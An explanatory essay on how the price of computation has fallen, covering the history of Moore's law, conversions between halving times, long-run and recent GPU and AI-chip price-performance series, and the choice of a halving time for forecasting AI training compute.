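# Moore's law, the falling price of computation, and the choice of a halving time for hardware prices

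## What the price of computation is and how its decline is expressed

The price of computation is what a buyer pays for a fixed amount of calculation. It has fallen for most of the past century, faster in some periods than in others. People usually express the fall as a halving time, which is the number of years it takes the price to drop by half. Many people call this trend "Moore's law", but the observation that the engineer Gordon Moore published in 1965 was about a related but different trend, in the number of components on a chip.

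AI forecasters need the halving time because the largest training run (the single computation that produces a model) a developer can afford equals the developer's budget multiplied by the computation a dollar buys. On a fixed budget, a run that costs a hundred times too much today becomes affordable in ten years if the price of computation halves every 1.5 years, and in 27 years if it halves every 4.1 years. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 "biological anchors" report forecast when developers could afford to train an AI as consequential as the industrial revolution, assumed a halving time of 2.5 years.

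### From the speed of a chip to the price of an operation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, and the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a European Union publication, uses the same unit. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as kilometres do to kilometres per hour, but older texts write "FLOPS" for either.

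Developers train most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, one of the best-known GPUs, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. In a 2026 series on chip purchases, Epoch AI put the H100's 2023 price at $30,000. Dividing the speed by the price gives 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. This is the chip's price-performance, the quantity that most published series track.

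Price-performance is not yet a price of computation, because the buyer has paid for a machine and not for any particular number of operations. How many operations the money ends up buying depends on how long the machine runs and how busy it is:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × seconds of use / money paid

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. Cotra assumed a utilisation of about one third and spread the purchase price over a working life of two years, or 63 million seconds. On those assumptions, an H100 performs about 2 × 10²² FLOP over its working life, or 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A budget of $100 million would then buy 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if chips were the only expense.

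The formula also works for a rented chip. At a rent of $3 an hour, to take a round number, a dollar buys 1,200 seconds, and at the same utilisation an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time. (Buying the chip for $30,000 and using it for two years works out at $1.71 an hour.)

As long as utilisation and working life stay the same, FLOP/s per dollar and FLOP per dollar grow at the same rate, so a halving time for one holds for the other. The rates differ when engineers learn to keep chips busier or owners keep them longer. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40%, for example, doubles FLOP per dollar once, with no change in the hardware. The difference matters when comparing Cotra's assumption with the record, because she forecast FLOP per dollar and most of the data are in FLOP/s per dollar. In a 2022 analysis of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI plotted both on one chart alongside Moore's law and warned that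 they are not quite comparable.

### What Moore said, and where the eighteen months came from

Moore's first forecast was about manufacturing. He was then directing research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, and he wanted to know how many components (such as transistors, resistors and diodes) it made sense to put on one chip.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that at any given time the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. Adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because the same piece of silicon in the same package carries more of them. Past a certain point, too many of the finished chips are faulty, and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to keep doubling for at least ten more, reaching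 about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He had little evidence for this trend, since he drew his line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Moore's only forecast about money in the article was that the manufacturing cost per component would fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. That is equivalent to halving about every eighteen months, though the famous eighteen-month figure has a different origin.

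Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the growth in components per chip since 1959, about 65,000-fold on his annual doubling rule, into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly removing wasted space. He thought such cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

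Moore had also changed what he was counting. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a history of the phrase, points out that the 1965 forecast was about the chip with the cheapest components, while the 1975 forecast was about the most complex chip anyone made. The component counts of the two can differ widely. When Moore plotted Intel's products in 1979, most fell below his line by a factor of between 10 and 1,000.

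Moore never gave eighteen months as a doubling time for components. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) quotes him telling a conference, "House said 18 months, not me," referring to the Intel executive David House. In Moore's recollection, reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, House started from the two-year doubling of components, added that transistors were also getting faster, and concluded that computer performance would double every eighteen months. The figure then ended up on Intel's website, and people began applying it to transistor counts, which it fits badly. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every eighteen months would have given about 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million, as Tuomi notes. Doubling every two years would have given about 52 million.

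By the 1990s writers were using "Moore's law" for a doubling of the processing power of a chip, a doubling of the power of whole computers, and a halving of the price of computing power, each in eighteen months. Any of these might be true, but none follows from Moore's forecasts. A chip with twice the transistors need not do twice the arithmetic, because many of them may be used for memory, as most of the Pentium 4's were. A computer's power also depends on its software and on parts other than the processor. The price a customer pays includes the seller's profit, which can change independently of the cost of making a transistor. Moore's one forecast about money concerned the cost of making a component, not the cost of performing an operation. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on Cotra's model, concludes that anyone interested in computing performance should measure it directly.

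### Converting between rates

Authors state the same rate in several forms. If the price halves every *T* years, then FLOP per dollar doubles every *T* years, and three conversions follow:

- FLOP per dollar grows each year by 2^(1/T) − 1.
- It grows by an order of magnitude in 3.32 × T years, because 2 multiplied by itself 3.32 times is 10.
- Over *n* years it grows by a factor of 2^(n/T).

In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, showed the current trend in AI chips in three forms: growth by a factor of 1.49 a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. The last is equivalent to just under six years per order of magnitude (1/0.17), which is the form older sources often use. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), for instance, gives a long-run figure of 7.7 years per order of magnitude for FLOP/s per dollar. Dividing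 by 3.32 converts this to a halving time of 2.3 years.

The annual percentage growth in FLOP per dollar is larger than the annual percentage fall in price. With a halving time of 2.5 years, a dollar buys 32% more computation each year, while the price of a given computation falls by 24%.

| Halving time (years) | Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | Years per order of magnitude | Gain over 10 years | Gain over 30 years |
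|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 78% | 4.0 | 320× | 34 million× |
| 1.5 | 59% | 5.0 | 100× | 1 million× |
| 2 | 41% | 6.6 | 32× | 33,000× |
| 2.5 | 32% | 8.3 | 16× | 4,100× |
| 3.5 | 22% | 11.6 | 7.2× | 380× |
| 4.1 | 18% | 13.6 | 5.4× | 160× |

Small differences in the halving time *T* compound. If *T* is 2.5 years instead of 2, the price of computation is twice as high after a decade and eight times as high after thirty years. The thirty-year prices implied by the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of about 200,000.

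### The choices behind a price series

Any figure for *T* depends on which costs its author counts. A developer who buys chips still owns them when the training run ends, so only part of the purchase price belongs to that run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, and the training run itself $40 million, which covers energy and the value the hardware lost during training. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve, halving in a little over two years, so their cost estimate already depends on a halving time. Rental cost is simpler to calculate, as the hourly price times the number of chip-hours, but it includes the cloud company's costs and profit. Estimates based on rent were about twice as high on average. The two methods gave similar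 growth rates, which supports the trend estimates but not the cost estimate for any single model. A series that prices only the chip also omits much of the cost, since chips made up just 44% of the combined hardware and energy cost.

Nearly all series use peak speed, because that is the number manufacturers publish on their specification sheets. Actual training runs achieve 20% to 70% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI. This shortfall would not affect the halving time if it were constant, but it may not be. Chips sit idle when they have to wait for data from memory, and in the same 2023 data, peak speed doubled every 2.3 years while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory doubled only about every four years.

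Peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 is about 15 times faster with 16-bit numbers than with ordinary 32-bit ones, and about 30 times faster with 8-bit integers. A price series that sticks to 32 bits misses these gains, and one that changes format partway through shows a sudden jump that will not recur every few years. Which chip is the best value also depends on the format. In Epoch's 2023 data, the best value at 32 bits was a consumer card from AMD, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, but with 4-bit integers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value. Developers can't always use the fastest format, because lower precision can make a model less accurate. To adjust for format, Epoch AI's 2026 series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip doesn't score higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers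 half as long.

A price series also depends on whether it follows the best chip or the average one, and on how the average is weighted. Epoch's 2022 analysis counted every GPU model once, regardless of sales. The 2026 series weights each chip by the money spent on it, and by that measure the average dollar at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. A dollar spent on the TPU v6e, an AI chip designed by Google, bought 3.6 × 10¹². Part of that gap exists because Google gets its chips at close to production cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. An outside buyer would probably have paid more than Google did for the TPU v6e.

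The last step is to adjust for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* converts all prices to 2024 dollars with the US consumer price index, because no price index exists specifically for AI goods. Its staff describe some debate over this choice, but consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought. The adjustment is modest over short periods. In Epoch's 2026 series, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year in constant dollars and by 45% in current dollars. A forecaster who projects budgets in constant dollars has to use the constant-dollar rate for computation as well, because using the current-dollar rate would subtract inflation twice.

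## The long-run rate and the slowdown after about 2008

The longest price series for computation, in Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), starts with clerks adding figures by hand. Nordhaus gathered speeds and prices for 253 devices, including abacuses, mechanical calculators and personal computers. He estimated that computation became about seven trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006, which is about 43 halvings, or one every 3.6 years. This average is of little use to a forecaster because it mixes almost a century of very slow progress with sixty years of very fast progress.

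### How Nordhaus compared clerks with computers

Nordhaus measured the power of a machine in multiples of a person with pencil and paper. One unit is the speed of someone who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. To put addition, multiplication and memory on one scale, he used a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

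The denominator is the average time per operation when there are seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator is roughly the number of bits of information each operation handles, so a machine scores higher if it works on longer numbers or has more memory. The person with the pencil averages 16 seconds per operation. Five-digit numbers take up about 16 bits and the person has hardly any memory, so the numerator is around 15 and the power is about one.

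Nordhaus estimated that one FLOP/s is equivalent to about 475 of his units. His prices are therefore not prices per FLOP, but his halving times are comparable with those of a FLOP series as long as this ratio stays roughly constant.

Addition and multiplication times are a poor guide to what a modern computer can do, so Nordhaus changed measures as the machines changed. For early electronic computers, he used an index that Kenneth Knight of RAND had calibrated against the performance of real machines. He then used millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and later suites of test programs, the best known of which come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Chaining measures together could let errors build up, so a colleague checked the result by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The Dell was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful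 as a person by Moravec's formula and 4.1 × 10¹¹ times as powerful by the chained index, which is close agreement over eleven orders of magnitude.

To calculate the cost per computation, Nordhaus assumed that owners pay 10% a year in interest, lose 10% a year in depreciation and use the machine for 2,000 hours a year. He added operating costs and adjusted for inflation with the price index for GDP. Ten per cent depreciation seems about right for an adding machine and much too low for a personal computer. But even if modern computers lose 50% a year, their capital cost is only three times what he assumed, a difference of fewer than two halvings out of 43.

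The data from before 1945 are the weakest. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Still, progress was almost certainly slow. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five events.

To find the rate in each period, Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of the price and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after. He gives the slopes as continuous rates, which are larger than the year-to-year percentage falls in price. Dividing 0.693 by the continuous rate gives the halving time.

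| Period | Continuous rate of decline (% a year) | Fall in price over one year | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6 | 0.6% | over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 36% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 35% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 30% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 52% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 46% | 1.1 |

Of these changes in slope, only the break around 1945 and the acceleration in 1985 clearly stand out from the noise. A separate test put the first break in 1944, though neighbouring years fit about as well. The slight easing after 1995 could be due to chance. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period before 1985, and when he compared the median machines of successive decades, that slowdown started earlier.

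Since 1945 the price of computation has fallen at an average continuous rate of 45% a year, which is a halving time of 1.5 years. But decades differ a lot from this average, and one decade can be a poor guide to the next. A forecaster in 1985 who extrapolated from the previous ten years would have expected computation to become about nine times cheaper by 1995. On Nordhaus's estimates, it became about 1,700 times cheaper.

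### Other long-run estimates

AI Impacts compared Nordhaus's work with several other long series. Most of them give similar rates, partly because they share data. Moravec's collection of machines was a main source for Nordhaus and for Koh and Magee, who added some later machines. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series to 2014. Sandberg and Bostrom, in their 2008 roadmap for emulating a human brain, used a different collection, John McCallum's list of processor prices and speeds.

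AI Impacts therefore treated Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate as more independent, though it suspected that all the series shared some sources. It was comparing their estimate with the one in Nordhaus's 2001 draft, *The Progress of Computing*. The 2007 version also takes its performance figures for machines up to 2003 from McCallum, so the agreement between Nordhaus and Sandberg and Bostrom is weaker evidence than it looks.

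| Series | What it measures per dollar | Period | Years per factor of ten | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 draft | standard operations | 1940–2001 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | standard computations | 1945–2006 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 2000–2014 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 1940s–2000s | 5.6 | 1.7 |
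| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | 1940s–2000s | 7.7 | 2.3 |

Muehlhauser and Rieber's long-run figure comes from a gain of 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years. Sandberg and Bostrom's 95% confidence intervals convert to halving times of 1.6 to 1.8 years for MIPS and 2.0 to 2.8 years for FLOP/s.

The slowest rate in the table is the only one for floating-point arithmetic, which AI training uses. Sandberg and Bostrom measured it with LINPACK, a test in which the computer solves systems of linear equations. They found that a machine's FLOP/s rises roughly as the 0.89 power of its MIPS, so computers have improved less at floating-point arithmetic than at executing instructions in general. This would lengthen the time per factor of ten from 5.6 years to 6.3, which explains about a third of the difference between the MIPS and FLOP/s rates. The rest may be noise, since the FLOP/s interval is wide.

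AI Impacts also found a list of prices per FLOP/s on Wikipedia, which implies that prices fell by a factor of ten every four years over the long run. It set the list aside because only two entries were from before 1990 and many of the claims had no good source. I think that was reasonable, but it means the long-run rate for floating-point arithmetic depends on a single series.

All the estimates show unusually fast progress from the 1990s onwards, at a factor of ten every 3.5 to 4 years, or a halving every 1.1 to 1.2 years. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series averages that pace until 2014 but turns down sharply in its last few years.

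### What AI Impacts found in 2017

People who predicted when the hardware for human-level AI would become cheap often assumed that the fast rate would continue. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) examined whether it had, which required better data than the long-run studies did. Katja Grace's *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (2017) explained that a data point that is wrong by a factor of a thousand does little harm to a trend covering fifteen orders of magnitude, but errors that large would hide recent progress of half an order of magnitude.

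AI Impacts first looked for the cheapest kind of hardware. Top supercomputers cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, and the cheapest of a few popular central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run most computers) cost about $0.71. In 2015, renting from a cloud company had cost around a hundred times as much as other options, and the price had only halved since. GPUs were far cheaper, at about $0.03 per billion FLOP/s for the best one, so the study tracked their prices.

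It used two datasets:

- **Peak speeds and launch prices.** These came mostly from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD GPUs, plus Intel's Xeon Phi processors. AI Impacts looked at 32-bit speed and left out machines with no listed price.
- **Test scores and market prices.** The company Passmark publishes a list of the GPUs that offer the best performance for their price on its own test. AI Impacts recovered old versions of the list from the Internet Archive. The very best scores jumped around and looked like errors, so it used the 95th percentile of the top 50 as its measure of the cheapest hardware.

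In the first dataset, price-performance improved at a rate of a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, which is a halving time of 3.0 to 4.8 years. The Passmark data gave a halving time of 3.7 years. Both are about three times as long as the 1.2 years of the previous quarter-century, and longer than the 2.3 years of the long-run FLOP/s series. Neither dataset showed any further slowing between 2011 and 2017, so progress seems to have dropped to a lower but steady rate before or around the time the data begin.

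AI Impacts acknowledged problems with these numbers. Different versions of the same test sometimes gave very different results for the same machine. The researchers found many errors by noticing implausible results, and they warned that this method tends to miss errors that look plausible. Grace also noted that computation in 2017 was often much cheaper than past trends would have predicted, which is odd if progress had been slow for years. Either the conversions between measures were wrong, or there had been a burst of faster progress that does not appear in the data.

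### The 2019 estimates

The follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), used more data, including 38,138 market prices for 352 GPUs, and treated number formats separately. The third row of the table below is for fused multiply-adds, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step. Nvidia had recently added special circuits for this, called Tensor Cores, to its GPUs.

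| Type of arithmetic | Halving time, launch prices (years) | Halving time, market prices (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 16-bit | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 16-bit fused multiply-add | 1.2 | 1.4 |

AI Impacts preferred the market prices because they are closer to what people paid. These prices rose in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of GPUs, but leaving out 2017 and later years only shortens the 32-bit halving time from 5.1 to about 4.8 years.

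The number format matters far more. In the 2010s, progress was very slow for 32-bit arithmetic but about as fast as in the 1990s for fused 16-bit operations. The fast rate covers only about five years, though, and much of it comes from Tensor Cores, which roughly tripled price-performance. AI Impacts suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was catching up as designers gave it more of the chip's area. Designers can't keep doing that indefinitely, so the 1.4-year figure is a poor basis for a long forecast.

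For CPUs, the 2019 figure that Epoch AI credits to AI Impacts is a halving time of 2.3 years. This matches Sandberg and Bostrom's long-run rate, so it is not separate evidence about the 2010s. (Epoch AI's own, larger set of GPUs later gave 2.5 years.)

### Testing the slowdown on a single kind of chip

AI Impacts compared the peak speeds of recent GPUs with historical data mostly from CPUs and other measures of performance, so the change of measure could in principle have produced the slowdown. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) provides a check, because it used SPEC tests throughout to follow CPUs from 2000 to 2022. It matched the test scores to inflation-adjusted release prices and estimated separate rates for the periods before 2005, from 2005 to 2015, and after 2015.

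SPEC measures both how quickly a computer finishes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. The second measure, throughput, favors chips with several cores (processing units that work side by side). It is also closer to AI training, which is highly parallel. The table converts Coyle and Hampton's rates to halving times. The last row uses Epoch AI's data on peak 32-bit speeds.

| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
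|---|---|---|---|
| CPU throughput, integer | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| CPU throughput, floating-point | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| CPU single task, integer | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | no clear fall |
| CPU single task, floating-point | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | price rose |
| GPU peak speed | – | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

The slowdown appears in every CPU measure, so it is not just a result of switching from CPUs to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s and "not earlier", but this is hard to reconcile with their own CPU results, where the rate of decline roughly halves after 2005. The table can't date the change precisely because they chose 2005 and 2015 as break points. They chose 2005 because engineers could by then no longer keep raising clock speeds without overheating the chip. The SPEC results come mostly from high-end servers, which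 may not be typical of the computers people buy.

GPU prices fell faster than CPU prices, but their decline also slowed. Coyle and Hampton's rate of decline for GPU prices in 2005–2015 is faster than AI Impacts' rate, probably in part because they fitted a trend to all the GPUs in the data, while AI Impacts looked only at the cheapest. Manufacturing may also explain the slow progress in the years AI Impacts studied. According to Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), Nvidia and AMD launched GPUs on a new manufacturing process in 2011, skipped the next process because of its cost, and did not move to a better one until 2016.

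However, following one type of chip can exaggerate a slowdown, because buyers can switch to a better type. Coyle and Hampton built combined indexes to account for this. After 2015, the price of the combined product halved every 16 years if GPUs grew from 1% of computing in 2006 to 5% in 2022, and every 3.6 years if they grew to 50%. Nobody has good data on the true share. AI training had already moved to GPUs, so the GPU row is the relevant one for it, and the gain from switching away from CPUs will not happen again.

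### The dispute over processor prices

Official statistics show a much sharper slowdown. Flamm reports that the US producer price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, by 11% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2011, and by 3% a year from then until early 2015. The last rate corresponds to a halving time of 23 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing the index in 2015, apparently for confidentiality reasons.

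Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that most of this slowdown was a measurement error. The official index used a matched-model method, which compares a chip's price with the price of the same chip a few months earlier. Suppose a chip costs $300, and a year later the manufacturer releases one twice as fast for the same price. If the old chip's price drops to $150, the method records a 50% fall. If the old chip stays at $300, the method records no change, even though buyers can now get twice the performance for their money.

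Intel's price lists changed in this way. Every desktop chip that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. The share was about 60% for chips introduced between 2004 and 2009, and about 20% for later ones. Byrne and colleagues could not tell why, because only Intel knows what customers paid. Intel may have decided to earn more from its older chips, or it may have kept giving customers discounts that no longer appeared on the list.

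Byrne and colleagues used a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how price depends on quality and then tracks the price of a fixed level of quality. They measured quality by SPEC scores and relied on prices from early in each chip's life, when list prices were more likely to be accurate. From 2009 to 2013, their preferred index fell by 42% a year, a halving time of 1.3 years. The official index for the same chips fell by 6% a year over that period, a halving time of 11 years.

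Flamm thinks the slowdown is real. Some of his best evidence comes from memory chips, which are standardised, so there is less room for argument about quality. The export price of South Korean DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016. The annual fall in flash memory prices slowed from 27% to 13%. This is good evidence that chip prices in general were falling more slowly, but three companies made 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM by 2011, and changes in their profit margins may also have affected prices. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel had warned against treating chip prices as a measure of technical progress, even over fairly long periods.

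Flamm objects that the 42% figure leaves out important variables. Integrated graphics, power consumption and memory on the chip all affect what a processor costs to make and what buyers will pay for it, and a single performance score doesn't capture them. His own hedonic index includes many such features, and its decline slowed markedly. Byrne and colleagues had already tried an index based on technical features, and its decline also slowed after 2004. They concluded that features like clock speed had stopped being a good guide to performance. Flamm answers that a better list of features solves this problem, since a handful can explain 99% of the differences in test scores between processors.

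Flamm's method also has a weakness, because his regression includes a separate term for each generation of chip design. If a new generation offers better value, that term can absorb the improvement. The estimated price change then depends mostly on price changes for existing designs, whose list prices Intel had stopped cutting. Flamm also used retail prices, which should reduce the problem.

Byrne and colleagues were also puzzled that the official price index for computers was falling slowly by historical standards. If processors were getting cheaper so quickly, computers should have been too. In the press release *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope for better economic times ahead*, they suggested that the computer index might have similar measurement problems.

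A forecaster can avoid much of this dispute, because both sides were measuring something slightly different from the price of a computation. A hedonic index tracks the price of a chip with given qualities, but someone training an AI model can use many chips at once and mostly cares about price-performance. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of new Intel desktop chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and that their performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Together these trends imply a halving time of about 1.9 years. With Flamm's lower estimates of performance growth, 17% to 25% a year, the halving time is between 2.0 and 2.5 years.

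These rough figures show slightly faster progress than Coyle and Hampton's throughput results for 2005–2015 and much faster progress than the official index. They still point to a slowdown, since processor performance alone grew by about 60% a year in the 1990s. The flaw in the official index can't explain what AI Impacts found, because AI Impacts divided performance by price directly, counted new chips as they appeared, and used retail prices in the Passmark data.

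## How fast GPUs and AI chips have become cheaper

AI Impacts' halving times for GPUs ranged from 1.2 to 5.1 years, depending on the number format and the prices it used. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to narrow the range with a larger set of GPUs and estimated about 2.5 years. Later studies focus on the chips that AI developers buy, and their main estimates range from 1.7 to 2.6 years.

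### The 2022 study of 470 GPUs

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two existing datasets, one of 223 GPUs from the Median Group, a research organisation, and one of 413 GPUs from a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues. After removing duplicates, they dropped GPUs released before 2006, because they could not check the older cards' speeds against manufacturers' data sheets and because those cards did little except graphics. This left 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021.

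They plotted the logarithm of each GPU's 32-bit speed per dollar against its release date and fitted a straight line, since steady percentage growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The slope gives a halving time of 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Speed alone doubled slightly faster, every 2.31 years, so the price of a typical GPU rose by only about a third over the fifteen years.

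For 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, the halving time was 2.07 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that this partly reflected a one-off gain from researchers moving to better-value chips, since the early machine-learning GPUs offered middling value while the latest were among the best on the market. The group is also small, and the figure for all GPUs falls well within its interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years.

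The slowest rate, a doubling every 2.95 years, is for the GPUs with the highest FLOP/s per dollar in each month. This rate differs from that of the full set by a statistically significant amount. Over fifteen years, the average GPU would improve about 68-fold and the best about 34-fold, so the lead of the best-value GPUs would shrink by about half. The study does not explain why. One possibility is that the trend for the best-value GPUs depends on a few unusual bargains, and early bargains make the improvement look slower.

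The 91 GPUs with usable data for 16-bit arithmetic gave a halving time of 2.30 years. The interval, 1.69 to 3.62 years, is too wide to show whether progress was faster for 16-bit than for 32-bit arithmetic.

All these rates are much faster than the 4.4-year halving time that Epoch AI quotes from AI Impacts for 32-bit arithmetic. AI Impacts followed only the cheapest GPUs, which left few data points (nine for fused 16-bit operations). This method also seems to give a slower trend, judging by the cheapest GPU of each month in Epoch AI's data. It doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because those GPUs still improved faster than AI Impacts' did. The Median Group had earlier estimated a halving time of only 1.5 years, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found errors in that work, which the group then corrected.

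A single straight line also does not show the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found in Epoch AI's GPU data. Their halving times were 2.1 years before 2015 and 3.7 years afterward. Over fifteen years, that gives about 5.9 halvings, or one every 2.5 years, so the two analyses agree on the total. But a forecaster who used the 2022 average assumed that 32-bit progress would return to a pace it had not kept since about 2015.

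### Gains that 32-bit figures leave out

The 2022 study focused on 32-bit arithmetic because it had the most data there, but AI developers were already moving to formats with fewer bits. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), they went from 32-bit training to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's 2023 follow-up compared each AI chip's speed in these narrower formats with its own 32-bit speed. With Tensor Cores, chips were on average about 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers, 13 times faster with 8-bit integers and 18 times faster with 4-bit integers. The eightfold gain from 16-bit numbers is three doublings, or about seven years of progress in 32-bit speed.

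The follow-up's price trend is nevertheless for 32-bit calculations. It gives a halving time of 2.1 years (90% interval 1.6 to 2.9) for 33 AI chips and 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Google did not sell its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimated their prices from cloud rental prices, assuming a 40% profit margin.

At 32 bits, the AI chips were worse value than other GPUs. Developers bought them anyway, partly for their Tensor Cores, which a 32-bit comparison leaves out. Large training runs also need plenty of memory and fast links between chips, which cheap gaming cards lack. Our World in Data still charts 32-bit speed per dollar, but notes that training now typically uses faster formats.

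Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, looked at leading data-centre GPUs. A 30% yearly gain is a halving time of 2.6 years. This estimate covers more of the cost than most because Epoch AI divided the price of Nvidia's eight-GPU server, the DGX, by eight, so it includes the rest of the server and the connections between the chips. Epoch AI adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, whereas its 2026 series uses consumer prices.

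### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 series, which weights chips by spending, adds up all the chips that buyers purchased in each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (total processing performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed in bit-operations per second. The US government also uses this measure to decide which chips need an export licence. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 8 bits gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, the H100 provides 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar.

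The series covers 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. A line fitted to the logarithms of the quarterly averages gives a growth rate of 49% a year, or a halving time of 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or halving times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

Progress was very uneven. The table gives the averages for six of the quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip and scaled so that the H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100's.

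| Quarter | Share of spending on H100 and H200 | Share on GB200 and GB300 | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q4 | 86% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q2 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, most spending went to H100s, whose price fell slowly, and average performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year. Chinese buyers were also purchasing the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules and that offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Blackwell chips then took over within a year, and the average roughly doubled each year after mid-2024.

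This pattern makes the 49% figure an unreliable basis for a forecast. The average rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, or 40% a year, which implies a halving time of about two years. The fitted line is steeper because the averages dipped in 2023. Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the line to random resamples of the twelve quarters, so the interval reflects how well a line fits this period. It doesn't measure how typical the period was, and the period was so short that it included only one full change of generation.

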